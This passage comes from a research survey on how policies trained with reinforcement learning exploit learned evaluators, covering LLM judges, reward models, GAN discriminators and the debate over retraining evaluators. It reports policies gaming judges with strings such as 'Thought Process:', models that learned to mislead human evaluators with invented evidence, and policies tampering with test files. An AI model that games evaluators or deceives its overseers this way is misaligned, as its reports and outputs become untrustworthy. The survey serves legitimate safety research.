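| 7B | GPT-OSS-120B | No sign of growing exploitation | Mahmoud and colleagues |

The entry for the 35B judge is inferred from Lyu and colleagues' figures. The judge accepted "{" on 85% of problems, and one starting policy wrote it about 4% of the time, which gives an exposure of nearly 9, far above the threshold of 1.92. Only one run with a new judge broke the threshold rule, and its judge was not the 35B model. The 35B model activates only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, so the policy and judge were more evenly matched than their total parameter counts suggest.

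The clearest case is the 72B judge, which was ten times the size of the policy. Zhao and colleagues gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with just "Thought Process:", and the judge accepted about 90% of its answers. This happened despite a KL penalty, though its weight was only 0.01.

A smaller policy can therefore exploit a larger evaluator. The table can't show whether larger evaluators are harder to exploit on average, because the evaluators also differ in their training, their prompts and the tasks they graded. Most of the successful exploits also required very little capability from the policy.

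### Crude exploits

A *crude exploit* is something as simple as an opening phrase, a bracket or an empty sentence. Almost any language model can write one, so a weak policy can produce one by chance and repeat it. Whether the policy learns the exploit depends on whether it already wrote it often enough before training for the evaluator to reward it.

Skill at the task can make a policy less likely to learn a crude exploit. Lyu and colleagues found exploitation only on hard problems, where the exploit earned reward but few honest answers did. They did not vary the policy's skill, but a problem that is hard for one policy may be easy for a more skilled one, so training should reinforce the exploit less in the more skilled policy.

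This protection lasts only while the policy can do the task. Developers usually give stronger policies harder problems, and on those the crude exploit may again earn more reward than an honest attempt.

### Capability thresholds

Other exploits require a capable policy. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in simulations of traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They enlarged the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation, and compared the flawed reward with the true one. In five of the nine cases the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those it fell suddenly.

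In one traffic simulation, the agent controlled a few cars that had to merge onto a highway. The true goal was a short average commute, but the agent was rewarded for average traffic speed. Agents with small networks learned to merge while slowing the other cars only slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp, so that the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but made the average commute much longer, because the people on the ramp were stuck.

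Capabilities other than network size also mattered. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left its flawed reward about the same but lowered its true reward. In Riverraid, by contrast, larger networks raised the true score along with one flawed reward, which encouraged agents to survive while shooting as little as possible. The larger networks flew better and so passed more checkpoints.

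Pan and colleagues wrote these rewards by hand, so there was no learned evaluator for an agent to outperform. The results show that an agent may need a certain level of ability to reach an exploit, whatever the ability of its evaluator. Pan and colleagues also tested a far wider range of policy sizes than Gao and colleagues did, which might be why they found thresholds. A developer who sees no exploitation with a small policy can't assume that a larger one will behave the same way under the same reward.

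Such a threshold can arise from how likely a policy is to write a complicated output. Suppose a false proof convinces a judge only if all ten of its steps look sound. A policy that makes each step look sound half the time writes a convincing false proof about once in 1,000 attempts. One that succeeds 90% of the time at each step does so in 35% of attempts. With 256 outputs per training step, the first policy writes one such proof every four training steps, and the second writes about 89 per training step. This moderate improvement in skill makes the exploit about 360 times more common with the same judge.

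### Learning to convince people

The false proof is a *persuasive error*, a wrong answer that survives some actual checking. To write one, a policy has to imitate a good answer closely enough to mislead the evaluator.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) produces such errors. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one to answer questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other to write programs. Neither the training data nor the prompts encouraged deception.

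Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task. One was trained on human judgments of similar answers and arguments, and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses. For programming, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked programs mainly with a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 on average.

People then judged outputs that the models produced before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question. For programming, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgments. The table shows how their judgments changed.

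| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Human error rate | Wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 43% to 59% | 41% to 65% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 41% to 48% | 47% to 70% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31% to 46% | Up 18 points |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. With the first reward model, people did worse than chance.

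The evaluators reported that the reading model had learned to invent or selectively quote evidence, and to build consistent arguments on false claims. The programming model wrote partly incorrect programs that passed the evaluators' tests. Its code also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes people look for.

None of these people had supplied rewards during training. The policies learned from the reward models and the simple tests, but their errors also misled people. This supports Zhou's finding that convincing wrong answers transfer between judges, and extends it to human judges.

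The policies weren't more capable than people in general. For the reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the correct answers. But the evaluators had only three minutes, and the passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,800 words, which is far more than most people can read in that time. Whether a policy can exploit an evaluator therefore depends on how well it makes an error look right relative to how much effort the evaluator puts into checking that answer.

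The policies did need some skill to begin with. Wen and colleagues had first fine-tuned the reading model to imitate answers and arguments from an earlier collection, so it could already argue for a choice before reinforcement learning. They tested only 7B models, so their results don't show how small a model could learn to mislead or how much more misleading a larger one would become.

### Does a larger evaluator resist?

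The opposite strategy is to keep the policy the same size and strengthen the evaluator. This worked fairly well in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a policy of fixed size reached a higher gold reward with a larger reward model. But their reward models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the experiments used ordinary optimization, which is a milder test than a deliberate attack.

FAR.AI had warned that policies would exploit their helpers. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, it studied deliberate attacks by turning language models of different sizes into classifiers, for tasks such as spam detection, and searching for ten extra tokens that would make them misclassify a text.

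Larger models tended to be harder to fool, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could matter more than doubling the model's size, and occasionally more than increasing it tenfold. Even versions of the same model saved close together near the end of training varied considerably in how easily they were fooled.

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), a longer study by the same group, covered two model families with up to 14 billion parameters. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest model in one family almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to compare the lengths of two words.

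Two of the tasks used human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, the kind of data reward models are trained on. In the newer family, Qwen2.5, larger models resisted attacks somewhat better on harmlessness but not clearly on helpfulness. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026), which tested attacks on three Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, also found that the benefits of scale depended on the type of attack.

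Size helped more once the models had trained on examples of attacks. Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of resistance, but used more computation overall because each example required more computation to process. Larger models also resisted attacks better when the extra tokens appeared slightly earlier in the text than in training. Training did not reliably help any model when the tokens came at the very beginning.

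The two studies have conflicting results on training against a weak attack that just tries random tokens. In the first post, this training protected only the larger models against a stronger attack, but in the later study, small models benefited more than large ones. It is therefore too early to claim that larger evaluators generalize better from weak attacks.

Attackers had the advantage at every model size Howe and colleagues tested, because when a defender doubled the computation spent on adversarial training, an attacker could keep the same success rate with less than double the computation. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if the trend continues. But their main attack uses information from inside the model it attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about what a policy could find from scores alone.

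### When a judge's skill causes the error

More capable AI judges can make new mistakes. Zhao and colleagues gave their ten empty answers to Qwen2.5 judges of seven sizes. The smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters (0.5B), accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on ordinary answers hardly agreed with those of human graders. The 7B and 14B judges accepted fairly few empty answers and agreed well with human graders. The 32B and 72B judges accepted more of the empty answers. Averaged over five sets of questions, the 7B judge accepted 13% of them and the 72B judge accepted 67%.

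Zhao and colleagues suspect that the largest judges solve the question themselves, then compare their own answer with the reference instead of the answer they are grading. Removing the question from the prompt sharply reduced the errors, which fits this explanation. If it is right, a judge should also accept more empty answers to questions it can solve. The 72B judge accepted 88% on school arithmetic, 79% on harder school mathematics and 54% on competition problems. But a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge accepted slightly more as the problems got harder (83%, 88% and 89%), so the explanation can't hold for every judge.

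Asking a judge to reason doesn't reliably help either. When Zhao and colleagues had the judges reason first and took a majority vote over five verdicts, the 72B judge's average fell from 67% to 51%, but the 7B judge's rose from 13% to 40%. Zhou's judge, however, became far stricter when it had to compare its own solution with the one given. Being able to solve a problem protects a judge only if it checks the given answer against its own solution.

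Targeted training made more difference than the judge's size. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two judges on 160,000 ordinary verdicts plus 20,000 opening sentences cut from full solutions and labeled as wrong. These examples did not include the ten empty answers used in their tests. The resulting 7B judge accepted 0.1% of the empty answers on average, and the 32B judge accepted 0.8%.

Judges released in 2026 also reject most of these patterns. Lyu and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on the 14 patterns they had used to predict exploitation. It accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and it never accepted the other 12. Exploitation seemed so unlikely that they did not train a policy against this judge. Qwen3.6-35B also rejected nearly everything except a lone "{". One such error can be enough for a policy to exploit a judge by writing the pattern often.

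Rejecting these strings shows only that a judge resists crude exploits. Mahmoud and colleagues provide better evidence about persuasive errors. Their stronger judge mistakenly gave credit far less often than GPT-4o-mini and was more robust during training.

### Training a small verifier against stronger provers

A weak evaluator might also improve by training against policies rewarded for fooling it. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether a solution was correct, and larger "prover" models to write solutions in one of two roles. A "helpful" prover earned reward when the verifier accepted its correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover when the verifier accepted its incorrect ones. The verifier then trained on the new solutions, and the cycle repeated.

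The sneaky prover resembles the adversarial policies in Go because its reward depends on finding what a particular model misjudges. But its target, the verifier, keeps learning. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool and the helpful prover became more accurate. An evaluator smaller than the policy can therefore become more reliable. However, the verifier has to learn from solutions already known to be correct or incorrect, and developers often use learned evaluators because they lack such labels.

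Kirchner and colleagues also asked people to check the solutions under time pressure. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Both provers had learned to convince the same small verifier, and the difference depended on whether the reward also required the solution to be correct. Training against a judge without a reference answer cannot enforce that requirement.

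## What do GANs and adversarial imitation learning show about gaming a learned discriminator?

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier kept learning while other models were trained to fool it. Researchers had used a similar arrangement for a decade in *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which learn to produce images and other data that resemble a set of real examples. A GAN's *generator* turns random numbers into samples, and its *discriminator* estimates the probability that a sample is real. The two networks train against each other, so GAN research has long documented what happens when a model optimizes against a learned evaluator.

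### What the discriminator measures

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Networks*. If D(x) is the discriminator's output for a sample x, the discriminator trains to maximize

average of ln D(x) over real samples + average of ln(1 − D(x)) over generated samples.

The generator trains to minimize the same quantity. Suppose a certain image has a probability density of 0.2 among real images and 0.6 among generated ones. It contributes 0.2 ln D + 0.6 ln(1 − D) to the total, which is largest when D is 0.25. In general, the best possible discriminator gives

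D(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_gen(x)).

This score compares how common a sample is in the two sources. It doesn't measure quality directly, so a beautiful image gets a low score if the generator produces it too often.

Goodfellow and colleagues prove that, against the best discriminator, the objective reaches its minimum only when the generator matches the data exactly. The discriminator then outputs one half for every sample, and the objective equals −ln 4, or about −1.39. The proof assumes that the discriminator is always the best one for the current generator.

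### What a generator does to a frozen discriminator

Suppose real images are 20% cats and 80% dogs, while the generator produces 60% cats and 40% dogs. The best discriminator gives cats a 0.25 probability of being real and dogs 0.67. If the discriminator is then frozen, the generator can keep lowering the objective by producing more dogs until it produces only dogs. The table compares this frozen discriminator with one that is updated to stay optimal. Lower values are better for the generator.

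| Cats among generated images | Objective, frozen discriminator | Objective, updated discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | −1.21 | −1.21 |
| 40% | −1.38 | −1.34 |
| 20% (matches the data) | −1.54 | −1.39 |
| 0% | −1.70 | −1.24 |

This is a small example of overoptimization. Against the frozen discriminator, the generator appears to improve throughout, but its actual match to the data peaks at 20% and then gets worse. *Solving Min-Max Optimization with Hidden Structure via Gradient Descent Ascent* (2021) includes the related general result that, against a fixed discriminator, a generator that can choose any distribution does best by producing only the highest-scoring samples.

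The frozen discriminator's scores in this example were exactly right for the generator it had learned from, and they became misleading because the generator changed. A reward model is supposed to score an output the same way whichever policy wrote it, so freezing should in principle harm it less.

A KL penalty can stop the generator at the data distribution, but only if the penalty has the right weight. If the reward is ln(D/(1 − D)), it equals ln(p_data/p_gen) for the best discriminator. By Lambert's formula, a penalty weight β of 1 then reduces cats from 60% of generated images to exactly 20%, their share of the real data. With β = 0.5 they fall to 4%, and with β = 0.1 to about one image in 40 million.

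### How GAN training fails

Real GANs fall short of the theory even when the discriminator keeps learning. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) notes that the idealized proof assumes a search over every possible discriminator and generator. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) likewise limits the convergence result to discriminators and generators that can be updated directly as functions, whereas real training adjusts the parameters of neural networks. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the ideal analysis fails when models and samples are limited, and the discriminator's loss may be a poor measure of how good the generated samples look.

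In *mode collapse*, the generator produces only a few kinds of sample. Each sample may look real, so an evaluator that scores outputs one at a time can't directly penalize the lack of variety. An updated discriminator can penalize it indirectly by lowering its scores for the overproduced kinds, while a frozen evaluator keeps giving them the same high scores. For example, if the data contain ten equally common kinds of image and the generator produces only one, the best discriminator's score for that kind falls to 0.1/1.1, or about 0.09.

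*Cycling* happens when the generator and discriminator keep changing in response to each other without converging. When the generator draws only dogs, the best discriminator scores cats 1 and dogs 0.44. If the generator then switches to drawing only cats, the best discriminator scores cats 0.17 and dogs 1, and the generator returns to dogs. Smaller training steps can dampen these swings, but a discriminator trained only on the latest samples may still regain a weakness that earlier training had corrected.

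The generator's gradients can also vanish when the discriminator is too good. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016) describes how early samples are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty. Suppose the discriminator converts its raw score for a sample into a probability D of 0.001 that the sample is real. A small rise in the raw score then changes ln(1 − D) by only a thousandth of that rise, so the generator learns almost nothing about which bad samples are less bad. The usual remedy is to maximize ln D instead, which changes by 0.999 of the rise. An evaluator can thus be right about every output and still be useless for training, because the policy also needs a signal that distinguishes between its bad outputs.

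### Restricting the discriminator

Other remedies limit the discriminator. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) notes that an overconfident discriminator gives the generator a stale training signal, and that researchers usually respond by regularizing the discriminator, which restricts the functions it can learn.

One such restriction, the *gradient penalty*, penalizes the discriminator for changing its output too sharply as the sample changes. Suppose samples are points on a line, with real ones at 1 and generated ones at 0. An unrestricted discriminator can output 0 for everything below one half and 1 for everything above. That separates the samples perfectly, but the output is flat around the generated ones, so the generator gets no signal about which way to move them. If the slope must stay close to 1, the output has to rise steadily from 0 to 1,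 and every small step towards the real samples raises the score.

Limiting the discriminator's input addresses a different problem, which is that a discriminator will use any difference that separates the two sources, even an irrelevant one. If the real photographs all have a higher resolution than the generated ones, the discriminator can tell them apart by resolution alone, and the generator then learns about resolution instead of content. Removing that information forces the discriminator to use other differences.

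### When the discriminator supplies the reward

Ho and Ermon (2016) extended GANs from images to behaviour in *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL). An expert demonstrates a task, a policy attempts it, and a discriminator learns to tell their actions apart. The policy then trains by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's output as its reward. This resembles training a language model against a reward model, except that the discriminator keeps learning from the policy's newest attempts.

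*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learned to manipulate objects from camera images by imitating human operators. It describes the discriminator's tendency to associate incidental visual features with the expert as a critical vulnerability. For example, if the lighting differed between the operators' recordings and the robot's attempts, a discriminator could identify the expert by the lighting and give the robot no useful information about the task. Constraining the discriminator produced more informative rewards, and the robots trained this way clearly outperformed those trained with ordinary GAIL.

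A relevant feature can mislead a policy too. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark based on a game in which a player moves a peg to hit a ball, GAIL training looked stable but produced poor play. A direct test of the discriminator showed that its score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball. Good players do tend to stay close to the ball, and the expert's own training had rewarded this, but closeness alone doesn't win games, which makes this a case of causal Goodhart. The discriminator also scored each moment separately, so its score couldn't reflect what a move led to.

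The discriminator in that experiment was right only 55–60% of the time. In GAN theory, accuracy near 50% means the generator has matched the data, but here it more likely meant that the discriminator could not detect the differences between good play and bad. Low discriminator accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the policy is good.

### Rewards that depend on the formula

The formula that turns D into a reward can also create incentives. Both −ln(1 − D) and ln D rise with D, so they rank individual actions identically. But the first is always positive and the second always negative, and rewards add up over the steps of a task. If D is 0.5 at every step, so that the policy's behaviour looks exactly like the expert's, each step adds about 0.69 to the total under the first formula and subtracts about 0.69 under the second. The policy can then gain by prolonging the task under the first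 formula, or by ending it early under the second.

| Reward at each step | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| −ln(1 − D) | +6.9 | +69 |
| ln D | −6.9 | −69 |

The first formula rewards the policy for prolonging the episode, and the second rewards it for ending the episode quickly, regardless of what else it does. A policy that survives for a long time under the first formula may therefore have learned very little from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues (2019) set out to correct this "reward bias" in adversarial imitation.

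A language model usually receives one score for a whole answer, which avoids this addition. The sign of the reward can still matter. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a correctness check by the discriminator's output D, so a wrong answer earns zero. D is always positive and never exceeds 1. If the reward used ln D instead, a correct answer with D = 0.3 would earn −1.2, which is less than a wrong answer would earn.

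The discriminator can also be wrong about states that neither the expert nor the policy has visited. Goodfellow and colleagues note that their discriminator doesn't need to be defined where the data and generator densities are both zero. A real network still outputs some number there, and it may be high. Continued training tends to correct this error, because once the policy visits such a state, the discriminator is trained on those visits as examples of non-expert behaviour. If the discriminator is frozen, the error remains and the policy can keep collecting the false reward.

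### Frozen discriminators for language models

Since 2025, several groups have applied the method to language models. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat with access only to its answers. The discriminator was a copy of the student model that learned to give the teacher's answer to each prompt a higher score than the student's. The student then trained on those scores with GRPO.

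Ye and colleagues also tried a frozen discriminator to see whether the updates mattered. They first trained a student to imitate the teacher's answers directly, then trained a discriminator on that student's outputs for two epochs (passes through the data) and froze it. After about 300 steps of training against the frozen discriminator, the student was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When the discriminator was updated throughout, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. However, they chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, so length may have needed some attention in the stable runs too.

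Of the evidence here, this comparison comes closest to directly testing the effect of freezing the discriminator, but it doesn't prove that the frozen discriminator had large errors. As the cats and dogs example shows, even a perfect discriminator misleads a policy that moves far enough from the one it was trained on. If the student's answers had been somewhat too short, the discriminator would have correctly scored longer ones higher at first, and the student could then have made its answers too long.

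Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, used a frozen AI judge in place of a trained discriminator. The policy had to write research paper abstracts. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, saw one real and one generated abstract and had to pick the real one. The real abstracts all came from medicine and biomedicine, which the judge's prompt mentioned but the policy's did not. The policy's reward rose steadily, yet by the end 125 of 128 sampled abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. The wording varied, but the topic was outside the intended field.

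When the judge was trained alongside the policy, nearly all the abstracts ended up being about biomedicine. The variety of the abstracts fell at first, then returned to about its starting level. The updated judge and the fixed judge were different models, and only the updated one gave graded scores, so updating may not explain the whole difference in results.

The oyster abstracts are an example of mode collapse, which also happened with stories. Damani and colleagues trained a model to write stories that a fixed AI judge preferred to human ones. More than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. When they multiplied the judge's reward by the score of an updated discriminator, the stories became more varied and still won 22% of comparisons with human stories, up from 2% at the start. Stories from training on the judge alone won only slightly more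 often. They also tried strengthening the KL penalty, but no weight they tried kept the stories as close to human ones as the discriminator did.

### Old tricks that work again

Updating the discriminator doesn't guarantee progress if the discriminator forgets what it learned earlier. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) trained one language model in two roles. The policy answered questions, and the *critic* compared the policy's answer with an expert's and had to identify the expert's or declare a tie. Half of the critic's training examples came from a *replay buffer*, a store of the policy's past answers.

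They then removed parts of the method one at a time. The table gives the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, with a standard deviation of about 1.9 points for each figure.

| Removed part | Accuracy | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | Stable |
| Expert's answer for comparison | 36.9% | The policy's reward varied widely |
| Critic's reasoning | 35.9% | The critic declared every pair a tie |
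| Replay buffer | 35.4% | Severe oscillation after about 300 steps, then only ties |

Without the replay buffer, the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had lost the ability to detect it. The final accuracy was no better than the 35.7% the model reached by only imitating the experts' answers. The full method did much better but fell short of the 50.9% the model reached when an exact checker supplied the reward.

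Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) added replay to the method of Ye and colleagues in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They proved that the best score for separating a teacher's answers from a student's is the logarithm of the teacher's probability of giving an answer divided by the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. Suppose a teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and another 20%, while the current student does the reverse. The scores then differ by ln 16, or 2.8 points. If half the student examples come from a replay store in which the two kinds are equally common, the difference shrinks to 2.0 points. The student still moves in the right direction, but a temporary swing in its behaviour affects its reward less.

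Too much old material would bias the score towards mistakes the policy no longer makes, so replay helps only while the added stability outweighs that bias. In the experiments, half of each batch came from the store. During one run of 748 updates, the discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once, compared with six times without replay. Three AI judges consistently rated the resulting students higher, but only by 1 to 2 percentage points on average.

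### Which differences the discriminator learns

Discriminators for text also rely on irrelevant features, such as length. When Damani and colleagues gave their discriminator complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the policy's stories swung between long and short. When they instead gave it another model's short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, training became more stable and the policy earned more reward. This limits the discriminator's information in the way the earlier GAN work suggested, but someone has to decide which features matter.

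Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the training examples instead. They labelled some of the policy's own reasoning as good if it reached the expert's answer, and created bad examples by adding errors to expert reasoning. The label could no longer be inferred from style, because the good and bad examples both included text from the policy and from experts. The labels are imperfect, since faulty reasoning can still reach the expert's answer.

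The task also affects what the discriminator learns. In a program-repair experiment, Damani and colleagues found that a discriminator alone taught the policy to make small edits, as people do, but did not make the repairs more accurate. Bou and colleagues had more success with tasks whose short answers left little room for style. The table shows the policy's accuracy when rewarded by judges of two sizes, each trained alongside it, and by an exact checker.

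| Task | Smaller judge | Larger judge | Exact checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying four-digit numbers | 86.1% (0.6B) | 94.9% (4B) | 93.8% |
| Writing arithmetic expressions in code | 71.8% (1.7B) | 87.8% (32B) | 85.8% |
| Finding a molecule's chemical formula | 77.3% (8B) | 81.6% (32B) | 67.9% |

The judges received no labels showing which generated answers were correct. To distinguish generated answers from reference answers, the larger judges apparently had to learn something about arithmetic and chemistry. Runs with a judge lasted longer than runs with a checker, so the table doesn't show that a judge is the better reward. On the chemistry task, plain imitation of the reference answers reached 94.5%, well above all three.

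The larger judges gave better rewards even though, according to GAN theory, a discriminator can be too strong. Bou and colleagues reduced that risk by skipping most of the judge's updates whenever its recent accuracy was too high. Their judges also returned probabilities, so one wrong answer can score higher than another. The researchers suggest this is one reason the policy learned chemistry faster from a judge than from a checker, which gives no signal when every answer in a group is wrong.

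In the multiplication task, the judge's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy learned to give correct answers. The discriminator's accuracy in *KlaskTron-IL* was also close to 50%, but the policy played badly. Telling the two cases apart requires a separate measure of performance.

### Resemblance to the examples

A discriminator rewards a policy for resembling demonstrations, which helps if the demonstrations are good in the relevant way. Damani and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems in which the policy could also edit the file that tested its answers. Editing that file is tampering rather than exploitation of a learned evaluator. Policies trained only to pass the tests cheated in more than 96% of cases, with or without a KL penalty. Adding the discriminator cut the rate to 1%, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating.

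The formula for the best discriminator suggests why. If 96% of the policy's successful outputs cheat and 10% of the demonstrations do, cheating scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.96), or 0.09, and an honest solution scores 0.96. The cheating rate rose briefly around step 30, then fell back to almost zero. Damani and colleagues think that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognize it as typical of the policy. By the same logic, the discriminator would barely penalize a flaw that is common in the demonstrations.

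Generated text can also resemble real text without being true. Bou and colleagues trained a policy to write abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from a title alone. When people who had or were working towards a biomedical doctorate were shown a real abstract beside a generated one, they mistook the real one for the fake 55% of the time. The rate was 44% before this training, and 27% for abstracts written by Claude Opus 5. The later abstracts based their hypotheses on preliminary findings, as real applications do, but the policy had no findings to report, so it must have invented them. A discriminator that is given only the title and the abstract can't check such claims, and it rewards them because real abstracts contain similar ones.

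### Labels that cost nothing

Adversarial training can correct a discriminator at every step because samples are labeled by their source, real or generated, and nobody has to examine them. Ma and colleagues ran their baseline for 748 updates with at least 256 comparisons each, or more than 190,000 in total, without anyone having to judge a pair. That is nearly twice the number Gao and colleagues used for their whole study of reward models.

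A reward model has no such supply of labels. When a policy begins to write something new, the model's developers don't know whether it is an exploit or an improvement until a person, or another evaluator they trust, compares the new outputs. Treating every new output as bad would remove the need for these comparisons, but it would turn the reward model into a discriminator, which penalizes a policy for surpassing the examples as much as for exploiting the evaluator.

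Even automatic, accurate labels don't guarantee a robust evaluator. In Go, the rules decide every game automatically, so Tseng and colleagues could train their program against as many of the adversary's games as their resources allowed. After nine rounds, it still lost to a new version of the ring attack. The language-model discriminators stayed stable under a less demanding test, because each faced only the policy it was training, and no separate attacker tried to beat it once it was finished.

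## Does retraining the evaluator stop the exploitation?

Developers can retrain a reward model on a policy's latest outputs if someone can label them. In 2023, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that this largely answers FAR.AI's warning about helper models. Adam Gleave, who had managed the first Go project, accepted much of the argument. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about how many labels the retraining would take and whether people could supply them.

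### Does exploitation only cost extra labels?

Greenblatt's argument concerns *online* RLHF, in which people keep comparing the policy's new outputs while it trains:

1. The policy learns to exploit the current reward model.
2. The exploit then appears among the outputs that people compare, and they mark it down.
3. The reward model trains on these comparisons and stops rewarding that exploit, though it may still overrate others.
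4. The policy trains against the corrected reward model, and the cycle repeats.

The reward model only has to be right about what the current policy writes, not about every possible output, and each batch of labels allows a little more optimization before the next is needed. If so, an easily exploited reward model is one that needs labels more often. Greenblatt expected this need to shrink because he believed larger models learn more from each label. He also thought such failures would be harmless, since a policy stuck on an exploit is just less useful, and that they should show up early, while companies still have strong commercial reasons to fix them.

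Gleave agreed that ordinary RLHF works roughly like this. Developers keep the policy and can discard the reward model, so its remaining errors don't matter if the labels have steered the policy well. He thought that at worst the policy would move from one exploit to another and be useless, but probably not dangerous.

Gleave's first doubt was about how fast the number of corrections grows. Suppose an exploit has ten features that can each take two forms, giving 1,024 variants. If the reward model learns about each feature separately, ten corrections may be enough. If it learns nothing about one variant from another, it needs 1,024. With 20 features, the numbers are 20 and about a million. The rings in Go resemble the second case, since the defended programs never learned a general rule for them. Gleave said that if reward models behave this way, developers might as well drop them and have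 people score the policy's outputs directly.

He also expected future training to need more labels. He thought RLHF mostly brought out abilities that a model already had. Teaching a model to outperform people would take far more training steps, and exploitation might begin before enough new labels arrived.

Gleave also doubted the second step, which fails if people can't tell that the output is bad. Greenblatt agreed that the people giving feedback must not be fooled, but considered that a different problem from the reward model's errors.

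If Greenblatt is right, a fresh policy trained against a repaired evaluator will get further than the last policy did before gold reward falls, and each repair won't need more labels than the one before. If Gleave is right, fresh policies will keep finding exploits about as quickly, or the repairs will need more and more labels. The policy has to be fresh because the repaired evaluator has already been trained on the old policy's exploits.

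Rafailov and colleagues found that policies trained with DPO also get worse when training continues too long. This contradicts Greenblatt's earlier expectation that DPO would remove the problem entirely because it needs no separate reward model.

### Where the corrections come from

The closest match to Greenblatt's cycle is *iterated RLHF*, in which developers repeatedly collect comparisons of the current policy's outputs, train a new reward model and optimize the policy against it. The new comparisons train the reward model on the kind of text the policy now produces. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) predicts that reusing all the comparisons from earlier rounds will reduce overoptimization, but each new reward model then takes more compute to train than the last.

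For example, if people supply 10,000 new comparisons per round and each reward model trains on all comparisons so far, the tenth model trains on 100,000 and the ten models together process 550,000. Sampling a subset from every round instead would let each model train on 10,000, or 100,000 across all ten. Both approaches use the same number of human labels, so reusing them adds only computation. Keeping at least some old comparisons probably matters for the same reason that GAN-style discriminators need a replay buffer. Without them, a policy could return to tricks that the reward model no longer penalizes.

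Other researchers have looked for corrections that need no new human labels. Zhao and colleagues used the opening sentences of full solutions. A sentence such as "To solve the problem, we need to find the mode" contains no answer, so nobody has to check it.

Bukharin and colleagues selected outputs from their attacker that the target reward model scored above its average for ordinary answers and on which a second reward model disagreed with it unusually strongly. In each new comparison, they used one of these outputs as the rejected answer and an ordinary answer with an above-average score as the preferred one.

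Labels based on disagreement between two reward models are reliable only for large errors. In a test that measured quality with a gold reward model, disagreement was almost uncorrelated with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but had a strong negative correlation with the quality of the attacker's answers (−0.70). Disagreement can therefore identify gibberish, but it doesn't help much in deciding which of two competent answers is better.

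*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses the reward model's own scores to label its training data. After each policy update, the method takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in each group and trains the reward model to widen the gap between their scores. This alone can't correct an exploit, because if a padded summary has the highest score, it becomes the preferred example and the update increases its lead.

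They also gave the reward model the policy's *hidden states*, the internal activations it computes while processing a response. They trained only the component that reads these states and the final scoring layer, so updates took little compute. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy writing chat answers and a 2.8-billion-parameter policy writing summaries. The chat win rates are adjusted for length.

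| Reward model | Chat win rate | Summary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Updated on its own labels, without hidden states | 31.0% | 66.9% |
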